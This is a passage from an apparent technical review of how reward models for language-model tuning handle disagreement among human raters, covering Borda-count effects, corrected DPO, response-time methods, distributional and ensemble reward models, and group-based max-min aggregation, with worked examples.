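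Language models can easily cause such a shift, because they often produce several versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues warn that the number of near-duplicates partly reflects how developers sample and filter outputs. If the language model paraphrases C a few more times, the reward model may score A above B.

The amount of random error in raters' choices can also change which reply wins. With all three replies equally common, A wins. If the same raters chose more randomly, so that a 2-point preference had the effect of a 1-point preference, B would win. The ranking by average reward would stay the same.

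Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys to see how often sampling could change a ranking. They treated the answer options as outputs and estimated a reward for each option in each political group. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking on 306 questions (20%) and the winner on 136. For half of the rankings that could change, shifting less than 23% of the sample from one set of options to another was enough to change them.

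One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With equal sampling, the Borda winner was the third of four options, which was no group's first choice. The average reward favoured the fourth, "not at all likely". These results were calculated from survey answers, and no respondents compared pairs of outputs. They suggest the problem can occur with realistic splits of opinion, but they don't show how often it affects reward models.

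### Why anonymous choices can't reveal the average

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no training method can, in general, recover the average reward from anonymous choices alone. In their example, every rater gives output A a reward of 0 and always chooses the output they value more. In one population, half the raters give output B a reward of 3 and half give it −1, so B's average is 1. In another, half give B a reward of 1 and half give it −3, so its average is −1. Both populations split evenly between A and B, so any method must treat their labels identically and will get B's average wrong for at least one of them.

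Occasional mistakes don't remove the problem. In the first worked example, A won 57% of comparisons although B's average was 2.2 points higher. A population in which everyone preferred A by 0.29 points would produce the same 57%. Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility result to any continuous model of how preferences produce choices. They argue in part that a few raters with very strong preferences can determine the average while hardly affecting the votes. If 1% of raters preferred A by 100 points and the rest were indifferent, A would lead by 1 point on average but win only 50.5% of comparisons.

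*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) bounds how much average reward a method can lose in the worst case. Distortion is the best achievable average reward divided by the trained policy's average. For RLHF and DPO, worst-case distortion is at least roughly proportional to how sharply people's choices follow their preferences. With a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, distortion can grow exponentially or without limit, depending on how the developer samples the comparison pairs.

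An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, uses comparisons instead of scores to find a policy whose outputs do not lose on average to those of any other policy. Its worst-case distortion is about half the lower limit for RLHF and DPO without the penalty, and no method can guarantee less distortion. These limits apply to the least favourable populations, so losses on ordinary data could be much smaller.

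*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that identifying hidden types of rater from anonymous data requires rankings of at least three outputs. OpenAI collected such rankings for InstructGPT, but splitting them into unconnected pairs discards the information needed to identify those types.

### Two labels from the same rater

DPO would learn the average reward if the pool's choices matched those of a single person with average preferences. They don't, because the logistic function is curved. Let $\Delta$ be one rater's reward gap between two outputs and $\bar\Delta$ the average gap. Shirali and colleagues add the next term of a Taylor expansion:

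$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\Delta)] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta).$$

Suppose half the raters prefer A by 2 points and half are indifferent, so the gap has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. A person with the average preference would choose A 73.1% of the time. The correction lowers this to 68.6%, close to the true rate of 69.0% across all the raters. The method, called first-order corrected DPO, uses the corrected probability in the DPO loss, so the policy can learn the average gap of 1 from a win rate of 69%.

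The method requires an estimate of how much the reward gap varies between raters. Anonymous labels aren't enough to estimate this, but two labels from the same person are. Shirali and colleagues train a second model to predict the chance that one person makes two particular choices. Given the same pair twice, this model estimates how often a person would choose A both times. Subtracting the square of A's overall win rate gives the variance of raters' chances of choosing A, which is a quarter of the lasting component $\tau$ when nobody abstains. Dividing this variance by the squared slope of the logistic function gives the approximate variance of reward gaps.

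The two labels can be about different prompts, so a dataset with rater identifiers is enough even without planned repeats. The second model then has to generalise from pairs of different items to the same item judged twice, a case absent from its training data.

The correction works only when raters' gaps are fairly similar. In the example with a mild majority and a strong minority, the variance is about 41, and the formula gives A an impossible 156% chance of winning. Shirali and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with three types of rater and 40 possible answers. Ordinary DPO favoured answers in the middle, although the answers with the highest average reward lay on either side. The corrected version favoured these, and strengthening the correction beyond its theoretical value moved the policy further towards them.

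### Labels from every type of rater

If a representative of every type judges each pair, a developer can learn the average reward exactly, given enough data. The method uses only the pairs on which all types agree. If $\Delta_u$ is the reward gap for type $u$, and each type follows its own Bradley–Terry model, then

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose A})}{P(\text{all choose B})} = \prod_u \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u}.$$

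Among unanimous pairs, the probability that A wins is therefore the logistic function of the summed gap, which equals the average gap times the number of types. Shirali and colleagues train only on these pairs and multiply the gap in the DPO loss by the number of types.

The three types of reader show how this can reverse the usual result. The first type prefers a long summary to a medium one by 3 points, and the other two each prefer medium by 1, so long wins by 1 point in total. All three types agree only 9% of the time. When they do, they choose the long summary 73% of the time, even though medium narrowly wins when all the labels are pooled.

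When readers have opposing preferences, a unanimous vote requires at least one of them to choose against their own preference. Readers do this less often when they care more, so unanimous votes contain information about how strongly each type feels. The method therefore depends heavily on how accurately the Bradley–Terry model describes people's mistakes. If readers with opposing preferences never made mistakes, they would never agree, and their votes would give the method no information.

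Shirali and colleagues prove that this kind of method must discard the other 91% of items. With more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and reliably maximizes the average reward across types must ignore every item on which the types disagree. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type, average their scores and use the averages to relabel the data. This uses all the labels, but it takes more computation and requires knowing each rater's type.

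They also tested the unanimous-label method on Llama-3-8B, using real pairs of replies but simulated raters who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Reward models trained on ordinary pooled labels agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 93.9% for those trained on unanimous labels. For DPO the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. However, the simulation kept drawing labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so the comparison left out the method's main drawback, which is that pairs without agreement produce no usable label.

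### Response times

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the time each rater takes to choose to learn raters' average preference without knowing who they are. Someone who strongly prefers one output will usually decide faster than someone who finds the choice close, so response times can show how strong a preference is, which can't be seen from the choice alone.

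They use the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decision-making in psychology. In this model, a person gradually accumulates evidence for A or B, with some random variation, and chooses when the evidence reaches the boundary for either output. The average speed and direction of accumulation, called the drift, reflect the difference in value between the two outputs. Without decision times, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. In the first worked example, raters who prefer B by 10 points would take about a third as long to decide, on average, as those who prefer A by 3.

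Echenique and colleagues derive a formula that turns each choice and its response time into an estimate of that rater's drift. A quick choice of A gives a large positive number, a quick choice of B a large negative one, and a slow choice a number near zero. Each estimate is very noisy but correct on average, so the mean over many raters approaches the average preference, even if each rater gives only one label.

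The formula requires the distance to the boundary, which the method estimates from how often very fast responses occur. This assumes that all raters have the same boundary, meaning they are equally cautious. If they aren't, the estimate approaches the boundary of the least cautious raters. A careful rater who takes longer over everything would then seem to have weak preferences.

Reading time is another difficulty. Echenique and colleagues can correct for a fixed delay before raters start deciding, but not for one that varies unpredictably between raters. They suggest including length as a feature when longer replies take longer to compare. Raters may also check facts or take a break, and these delays could easily exceed the differences caused by preference strength.

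In simulations that followed the model, the error of the Bradley–Terry estimate stopped shrinking as the data grew, while the error of the response-time estimate kept falling. The test on real people used 13,793 choices that 98 participants made between a smaller sum of money today and $10 later. The researchers measured how closely the direction of each estimate matched the participants' average preferences, with 1 as a perfect match. With up to 5,000 choices, the Bradley–Terry estimate levelled off at about 0.993 to 0.994, and the response-time estimate reached 0.998. The improvement was small because the Bradley–Terry estimate was already close to a perfect match.

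Nobody has yet shown that the method improves a language model. Echenique and colleagues note that standard preference datasets don't record response times. MultiPref does, so it could be used for a first test, although its raters had to read two full replies before each choice.

### Is average reward the right target?

The methods above assume that developers should maximise average reward. Shirali and colleagues give a mathematical reason for doing so. A person's choices reveal only the differences in reward between outputs, so adding 100 points to every reward for one type of person changes none of their choices. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of each output's rewards ranks the outputs the same way after such additions. This excludes max–min training, which maximises the reward of the worst-off group, because adding 100 points can change which group is worst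 off. Equal weights are then the natural choice, though Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

Averaging raters' rewards with equal weights can still give some raters more influence than others. The Bradley–Terry model estimates a rater's rewards relative to how inconsistently they choose, and choices alone can't distinguish a strong preference from close attention. Suppose two raters care equally about getting the warm reply. One concentrates and chooses it 99% of the time, which implies a reward gap of 4.6. The other is distracted and chooses it 73% of the time, which implies a gap of 1. Averaging their rewards gives the careful rater's preference more than four times the influence of the distracted rater's.

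Economists have long debated whether such comparisons between people make sense. Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting procedure based only on individual rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Echenique and colleagues cite later work by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers showing that averaging becomes possible if people's gains and losses are comparable. Echenique and colleagues use response times to compare them, which is valid only if people are equally cautious.

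The Borda count avoids the problem by limiting each rater's influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it effectively replaces a rater's reward for an output with the output's position in that rater's own ranking. A rater who dislikes the lowest-ranked output by 1,000 points counts no more than one who dislikes it by 10. This can harm a minority with a serious need, as in the Pell Grant case, but it also stops a few raters with extreme preferences from controlling the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such raters could be dangerous.

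One of their examples makes the choice between rules concrete. Raters always choose the output they value more, and they fall into three groups.

| Output | 60% of raters | 30% of raters | 10% of raters | Average reward | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 25% |

A has the highest average reward and beats each of the others by 60% to 40%. B has the highest Borda count, because 90% of raters prefer it to C. Choosing A would give 40% of people the output they like least, while choosing B would give everyone their first or second choice. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count rewards broad acceptability more than strong support. Critics usually say it favours bland outputs over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike, but in the summary example, two thirds of readers prefer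 the bland medium-length summary to either alternative.

The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. A rater who likes A best can help it beat B by choosing C over B, even if they prefer B. This lowers B's Borda count without affecting A's.

Majority rule would choose A in this example. An and Du note that the Borda count can reject an output that beats every other in a direct vote, which many people would consider unfair. Training on each pair's majority label avoids this in principle, because the reward model then ranks outputs by how many majority contests they win (the Copeland rule), as Halpern and colleagues explain. But this method treats a 51–49 vote like a 99–1 vote, and it needs several labels for each pair.

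Majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose one third of raters rank three outputs A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) explains that no set of scores can reproduce these votes. Each winner would have to score 0.69 higher than the loser, but the three gaps around the cycle must add up to zero. The Copeland rule and the Borda count would both produce a tie.

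Dong and colleagues found that a more detailed reward model can make this problem worse. A simple model may treat two outputs as the same and miss differences that raters care about. A more detailed model separates them, but this may expose more circular preferences that its scores can't fit. In tests on three preference datasets, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

Developers who reject the Borda count can change the loss instead of the labels. *Differential Voting* proposes losses based on other voting rules, including Copeland. Researchers have also fine-tuned models to compare ways of handling conflicting labels.

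## Reward models that predict the spread of opinion

Some datasets have several labels for each pair of outputs but don't record which rater gave which label. The labels don't show who prefers what, but they do show how evenly raters split. A reward model trained on them can estimate how people would split over outputs that nobody has judged. This is useful because the policy keeps producing new outputs during tuning, and hiring several raters to judge each one would cost too much.

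### Ordinary reward models on contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the outputs of ordinary reward models already reflect disagreement among raters. They trained Bradley–Terry models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, first on the majority label for each pair and then on every rater's label. For HelpSteer2 they also trained regression models, which predict an output's helpfulness score directly.

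A reward model that captures disagreement should score the two outputs in a contested pair much closer together than those in an agreed pair. The regression model trained on combined labels scored them only slightly closer. Its average gap was 1.57 points when nobody rejected the majority's choice, 1.34 when raters significantly preferred opposite outputs, and 0.86 when most raters called a tie.

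The Bradley–Terry models also favoured one output about as strongly on contested pairs as on agreed ones, even after training on every label. Using every label lowered their confidence in general. On MultiPref, the average probability that the model assigned to the output it favoured fell from 79% to 67% on agreed pairs and from 66% to 58% on ties.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that even a perfect Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by moving two responses' scores closer together. The model therefore cannot distinguish a pair that splits raters evenly from a pair that every rater finds equally good.

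### A range of scores for each output

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which trains a reward model to predict the distribution of scores that different raters would give each output.

In one version, the model predicts a mean $r$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each output, which together describe a bell curve. The chance that a rater prefers A to B is then the chance that a random score from A's curve exceeds a random score from B's:

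$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice.

The other version predicts a probability for each of a set of evenly spaced scores, or bins. The chance that A wins is the probability that A's score is higher, plus half the probability that the scores are equal.

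Suppose two replies to the person panicking about a presentation both have a mean score of 1. The first is a practice plan that everyone finds decent, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second is a joke that some people love and others hate, with a standard deviation of 3. If raters compare the two directly, the votes split evenly, which doesn't show that the joke is the divisive one. Comparisons with other replies do:

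| Opponent | Plan wins | Joke wins |
|---|---|---|
| Weak reply (mean 0, standard deviation 0.5) | 92% | 63% |
| Excellent reply (mean 2, standard deviation 0.5) | 8% | 37% |

A single score can't account for the joke's results. If the joke beats the weak reply 63% of the time and loses to the excellent one 63% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model implies that the excellent reply beats the weak one 74% of the time, but the true rate is 99.8%. A wide range of scores for the joke explains all three rates, so a model can learn the spread from votes that don't identify the raters. A large spread indicates that an output's score depends on something missing from the data, such as the rater's identity.

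Siththaranjan and colleagues also measure hidden disagreement across a whole dataset. They divide the variance of the outputs' mean scores by the sum of that variance and the average variance within each output's range of scores. A result near 1 means that differences between outputs account for most of the variation.

They tested this measure on an Anthropic dataset in which raters were asked to choose the more helpful reply in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The bell-curve model scored 0.89 when trained on the helpfulness half and 0.77 on the harmlessness half, but only 0.53 on both together. The lower score revealed a conflict that wasn't recorded in the data, although it was between two sets of instructions and not between groups of people.

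### Learning from ties and strong preferences

Zhang and colleagues changed the loss to use more of the information raters recorded. Their model also predicts a bell curve of scores for each output, but it converts the difference between two scores into one of five labels. A difference of less than 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for either output, and a larger one is a significant preference for either output. The loss, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the predicted share of each label with its share among the raters.

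The table shows the predicted labels for two pairs that would both split a forced choice evenly.

| Pair | Significant preference, either way | Slight preference, either way | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two practice plans, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 | 3% | 45% | 52% |
| The practice plan and the joke | 62% | 25% | 13% |

Zhang and colleagues also account for raters often giving similar scores to similar outputs. During training, they treat the scores of the two outputs being compared as correlated, in proportion to the share of raters who called a tie.

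One reward model, trained on the HelpSteer2 dataset, predicts what share of raters would give an output each score from 1 to 5. Training it requires ratings of individual outputs, which most preference datasets lack.

They then used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well each model identified pairs on which raters had significant, opposing preferences. This is the chance that a model ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random uncontested one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For ordinary reward models, they treated a smaller score gap as a sign of disagreement. Accuracy is how often the model favoured the output that a rater had chosen.

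| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Bell curve, original loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Bell curve, five-label loss | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Shares of scores from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

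The best distributional model's AUROC was 0.16 higher than the best ordinary model's on each dataset. Each test set had only about 55 to 75 contested pairs, which gives every AUROC a margin of error of roughly 0.07 or 0.08, so the ordinary models were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

Even with this improvement, the model detects contested pairs poorly. Suppose 12% of pairs are contested and the model's disagreement scores follow bell curves of equal width for contested and uncontested pairs. At an AUROC of 0.648, a developer would have to flag about a third of all pairs to catch half the contested ones, and four out of five flagged pairs would be uncontested.

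The way Zhang and colleagues trained the model may explain its poor accuracy with the original loss. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' own tests, the bell-curve model was as accurate as an ordinary reward model, and Fang and colleagues also found the two comparable.

### Fixing the scale

Forced choices alone can't determine how large the spreads are. Fang and colleagues point out that doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so the joke's standard deviation of 3 has meaning only relative to the other numbers in the model. The five-label loss avoids this because its cut-offs are fixed at 0.5 and 1.5.

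Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two yes-or-no labels for each output, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2. If 98% of raters place the practice plan above 0 and 2% place it above 2, the mean must be 1 and the standard deviation 0.5. For the joke, the shares would be 63% and 37%, which imply the same mean but a standard deviation of 3.

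The experiments used cheaper labels, made by applying thresholds to each output's score from an existing reward model or an AI judge. On MultiPref, with a 3-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from 73.2% for a plain bell-curve model to between 78.4% and 82.1%. On a second benchmark, the results ranged from slightly worse to slightly better. Because the extra labels came from other AI models, some of the improvement may come from the information about quality in those labels rather than from a better estimate of human disagreement.

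### Opinions with more than one peak

A bell curve is a poor fit when raters split into two opposing camps. If half the raters score a joke 4 and half score it −2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 3. A bell curve with that mean and standard deviation puts 38% of raters within 1.5 points of the mean, but no rater gave a score in that range.

A reward model that predicts a probability for each of several ordered scores can represent both camps when raters are split. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes one such model. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that doesn't fix the shape of the score distribution in advance. A language model reads the prompt and output, and a small diffusion network, similar to those in image generators, turns random noise into a score. Repeating this 32 times gives a sample of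 possible scores, which can form several clusters.

They compared these samples with the individual helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2. The sampled scores formed separate clusters for 37.6% of outputs whose human ratings were at most one point apart, and for 63.2% of outputs that had received both low and high ratings. The model therefore predicts a split more often when raters disagree, but it also often predicts one when they nearly agree. With only three to five ratings per output, some of the apparent splits among human raters will also be due to chance.

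### Ensembles that split as raters do

A developer can also train several reward models and let their scores differ. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) call such an ensemble pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of replies A and B, the weighted share of models that score A higher matches the share of raters who prefer A. If three quarters of raters prefer the warm reply, models with three quarters of the total weight should score it higher.

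Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard, but Halpern and colleagues prove that a small one can come close. The number of members needed grows only in proportion to one over the permitted average squared error. They build the ensemble in steps:

1. Train one reward model to predict the share of votes for each output.
2. Subtract the ensemble's predicted shares from the real ones.
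3. Train another reward model on the remaining errors, then adjust all the weights.
4. Repeat until new members stop helping.

On MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two other datasets, ensembles of two to four reward models matched the vote shares better than could any single model that puts all its weight on one output. On a 3–1 vote, for example, such a model predicts 100% instead of 75%. This comparison favours ensembles, because a single Bradley–Terry model can also predict 75%. Ensembles have an advantage in tuning, because a policy tuned on one reward model moves strongly towards the winning reply, while each ensemble member can train its own policy. The developer can then sample from these policies in proportion to their weights, let users choose one, or show answers from several.

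The members of an ensemble don't necessarily represent real people. Suppose raters split evenly between warm and brisk replies on one prompt, and between long and short replies on another. An ensemble with one member that prefers warm, long replies and another that prefers brisk, short ones matches both votes. So does an ensemble that pairs warm with short and brisk with long. The vote shares don't determine which combinations of preferences the raters hold.

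### Margins from simulated raters

Vote shares aren't available when each pair has only one label. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, replace the missing raters with a language model. They asked Llama-3 70B to judge each pair ten times, with some randomness in its answers, and turned the votes into a margin $m$. A 10–0 vote gives a margin of 1, a 7–3 vote 0.4 and a 5–5 vote 0. The loss becomes

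$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big),$$

so training pushes the scores further apart when the simulated raters agree. The human label still determines which output should score higher.

To test the method, three people estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each output in 150 pairs. On the 106 pairs whose prompts had several good answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626. On the other 44 pairs, the correlation barely changed. A rise that small may be due to chance, and the estimates were only guesses about other people's opinions.

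The variation among ten answers from one language model also reflects that model's uncertainty, which may differ from how divided people are. The model could give the same answer all ten times to a question that splits the public. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on whether language models can simulate varied opinions is mixed. *Judging with Confidence* goes further by tuning AI judges to predict the distribution of human judgements.

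### Acting on a predicted spread

If people are likely to disagree because a prompt is ambiguous, the policy can ask the user what they meant, but common evaluations discourage this. Zhang and colleagues used their score-share model to find divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an AI judge. Among the ambiguous prompts they examined, a model asked for clarification in six cases, and the judge preferred a competing answer in five of them. The researchers recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks or evaluating them separately.

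A developer can also steer the policy away from contested outputs by using a low point in each predicted range of scores as the reward instead of the mean. At the first percentile, the practice plan scores −0.2 and the joke −6.0, so the policy would choose the plan.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined Anthropic data scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. The model that predicts a distribution over score bins did so 32% of the time when they compared answers by mean score, but 13% of the time when they used the first percentile. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2% with either method, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

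This caution makes more sense for harmful answers than for matters of taste. If a model avoided every contested reply, people who love the joke would lose an answer they want, and a minority could lose information it needs, such as advice about the Pell Grant.

The benefits on ordinary quality benchmarks are also small. When Wang, He and colleagues subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from each output's mean score, accuracy at picking the best of several outputs rose by less than 0.4 percentage points. Leaving the least certain 30% of decisions to someone else helped more, raising accuracy on one set of helpfulness comparisons from 80.8% to 88.1%. An ordinary reward model would also improve if it skipped pairs with nearly equal scores, so this gain may not come from the predicted spread.

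Those skipped pairs are good candidates for more human labels. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) recommends assigning more raters to items likely to divide opinion and fewer to items with clear consensus. It reports a moderate correlation between predicted and observed variance, but models often underestimated disagreement on the items where raters were most opposed. A developer relying only on these predictions would assign too few raters to those items.

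### One label per item

Distributional models can train on data with one label per pair, but such data are weak evidence of disagreement. Suppose raters chose the output that a reward model favours on 750 of 1,000 pairs, each judged by one person. Raters might split 75–25 on every pair, or they might be unanimous on every pair and the model wrong about a quarter of them. The model can distinguish these cases only by using patterns across similar outputs. Collecting several labels for a few pairs would provide a direct check.

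More labels per pair make the estimated split more accurate, but they don't show why raters disagree. Saravanan and colleagues showed that a developer can't determine from anonymous forced choices whether to average out noise, personalise the replies, or ask for more information. A predicted spread also doesn't identify who holds which view. A model may correctly predict that 60% of people want the warm reply and 40% the brisk one, but it can't determine which reply the next user would prefer.

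## Training with group labels

Group labels are easy to collect, and developers can use them to give each group different replies or to protect every group from being badly served by one shared policy. But membership in most recorded groups predicts individual choices only weakly, which limits what any of these methods can achieve. The methods also differ in the data they need during and after training.

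| Method | Labels needed for training | Information needed in use |
|---|---|---|
| A reward model for each group | Many from every group | The user's group |
| One model that receives the group as an input | Some from every group | The user's group |
| Groups found by clustering raters | Several from each rater, with identifiers | A few of the user's choices |
| A module that adapts from examples | Many from a range of groups, then 15–20 from a new one | The user's group |
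| One policy trained for the worst-served group | Enough from every group to score outputs | None |

### A reward model for each group

The simplest method divides the dataset by group and trains a separate reward model on each part with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a minority can lose when its preferences are not separated from the majority's. GPT-4 simulated two groups of raters with different preferences, and a single reward model was trained on both.

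| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

With twice as many raters in the majority, the model was already no better than a coin flip for the minority.

Separate models avoid this, but each has less data to learn from. If 10,000 labels divide 80–20, the minority's model gets 2,000. It has to learn even what both groups agree on from those labels, such as that a right answer is better than a wrong one. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, trained reward models for single groups on 15 or 20 examples each. These predicted the groups' opinions less accurately than language models fine-tuned on the same examples, possibly because the reward models overfitted.

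### One model that is told the group

A shared model can learn common standards from everyone and the differences from group labels. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) adds the group to the prompt as text. The loss stays the same, but text such as "The user is from Nigeria" now comes before the request.

The model can also receive the group as a learned vector $v_g$:

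$$r(x,y,g) = r_0(x,y) + v_g \cdot \phi(x,y),$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of numbers with which the language model represents the prompt and output. The vector changes how much each number counts for that group. Adding a constant for each group wouldn't work, because it would cancel out in the comparison, as a rater's general strictness does.

Describing a group in text lets the model use what it already associates with that group. This may help when the group has few labels, but it also brings in stereotypes, like those Occhipinti and colleagues found when they asked models to answer as a woman would. A learned vector starts without these associations, but it can't represent a group that was absent from training.

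Even accurate labels can produce a policy that stereotypes people, because tuning exaggerates small majorities. In the earlier example, 60% of one group and 40% of another prefer warm replies. If the policy initially writes warm replies half the time, then after full tuning with $\beta = 0.1$ it would send them to the first group 98% of the time and to the second group 2% of the time. If each person's preference stays the same, the same 40% of each group would nearly always get the kind of reply they don't prefer.

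### Groups found in raters' choices

Demographic categories may not be the divisions that matter. If the dataset has rater identifiers, a developer can look for groups in the choices themselves. Chakraborty and colleagues start with several reward models and repeat two steps:

1. Assign each rater to the reward model that makes their recorded choices most probable.
2. Retrain each reward model on the labels of the raters assigned to it.

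A rater can be assigned to the group whose model gives their choices the highest probability. Suppose a rater has made three choices, and there are two groups. The first group's model gives those choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, which multiply to about 0.50. The second group's model gives them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, which multiply to about 0.07, so the rater joins the first group. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) describes a similar procedure that then trains a separate policy for each cluster.

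The developer has to choose the number of clusters and needs several labels from each rater. If raters in two camps choose the kind of reply their camp prefers 90% of the time, three labels per rater place 97% of raters in the right camp. At 60%, three labels place 65% of raters correctly, and 21 labels place 83%. These figures assume the developer already knows what each camp likes.

In Chakraborty and colleagues' test, the procedure placed every rater correctly after four rounds, but this was an easy case, with 60 simulated raters split equally between two groups that GPT-4 was told to imitate. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, clustered 21 real raters from OpenAI's summarisation data. Reward models for two clusters correctly predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices, compared with 52.1% for a pooled model.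 All three were close to the 50% expected from guessing, although the researchers who made the dataset agreed with one another 73% of the time. The models had barely learned the task, so these results can't show much about the value of clustering. Shashidhar and colleagues also didn't compare their clusters with a random division of the raters, and they describe the work as preliminary.

Clusters can also supplement what a developer knows about an individual. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to describe each user's preferences, clusters those descriptions, and combines the user's own predicted scores with scores based on similar users. Together with repeated scoring for the same user, this improved results by about 3%.

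### Learning a new group from a few examples

Group Preference Optimization (GPO), the method Zhao and colleagues introduced, trains a small separate module to work out a group's preferences from examples. The language model itself doesn't change. It turns each prompt and output into a list of numbers, and the module reads these together with the group's preference for each output. Training repeats the following steps:

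1. Pick one of the training groups.
2. Divide its examples at random into a context set and a target set.
3. Show the module the preferences in the context set and have it predict those in the target set.

For context examples 1 to $m$ and targets $m+1$ to $n$, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{g,m}\left[\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\log p_\theta\big(s_i^g \mid x_{1:n},\, s_{1:m}^g\big)\right],$$

where $x_i$ represents a prompt with an output and $s_i^g$ is group $g$'s preference for it. A new group then needs only a context set, with no further training. The module's predictions can serve as rewards for tuning a policy.

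Zhao and colleagues tested GPO on opinion surveys, where the outputs were answers to multiple-choice questions and a group's preference for an answer was the share of its members who chose it. With 15 or 20 context examples, GPO matched the opinions of new groups better than the strongest alternative, by 7.1% on average across US demographic groups and 8.4% across countries. Unlike the countries, the US groups overlap, since one respondent can be a man, a Southerner and a Republican, so a "new" US group shares members with groups used in training.

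Predicting survey percentages is easier than predicting which of two long replies a group would prefer, and Zhao and colleagues leave long replies to future work. They also warn that GPO will reproduce a group's preferences even when they are harmful.

### The 80–20 example

Developers often want one policy for everyone, so they need a rule for combining the groups' scores. Suppose an 80% majority and a 20% minority judge three replies to the person panicking about a presentation. The third combines the other two, with a sentence of sympathy followed by a short list of things to do.

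| Reply | Reward for the majority | Reward for the minority | Average across people | Lower of the two rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 4 | 0 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Blended | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Brisk | 0 | 4 | 0.8 | 0 |

The average rule selects the warm reply. Pooled training does too, because the warm reply has a Borda count of 69% and the blended reply has 61%. The max–min rule, which maximises the reward of the worst-off group, selects the blended reply. Compared with the warm reply, it gives each member of the majority 1 point less and each member of the minority 3 points more.

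Group size affects the choice only under the average rule. That rule would also select the blended reply if the minority were larger than 25% of the population, while max–min would select it even if the minority were 1%.

Max–min ignores group size, which protects small groups but can also give one of them control. Choices reveal only differences in reward, so a developer can subtract 5 from all the minority's rewards without contradicting any of its labels. Its rewards for the three replies are then −5, −2 and −1. The minority now has a lower reward than the majority whichever reply the policy gives, so max–min selects the minority's favorite, the brisk reply, which 80% of people like least. The same would happen with a tiny group that disliked everything the model wrote.

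One remedy is to subtract each group's average reward under the reference policy from its rewards. If that policy produces the three replies equally often, the minority's rewards become −2.33, 0.67 and 1.67 in both versions, and max–min selects the blended reply again. This sets the zero point of each group's scale, but a one-point difference may still mean more for one group than for another.

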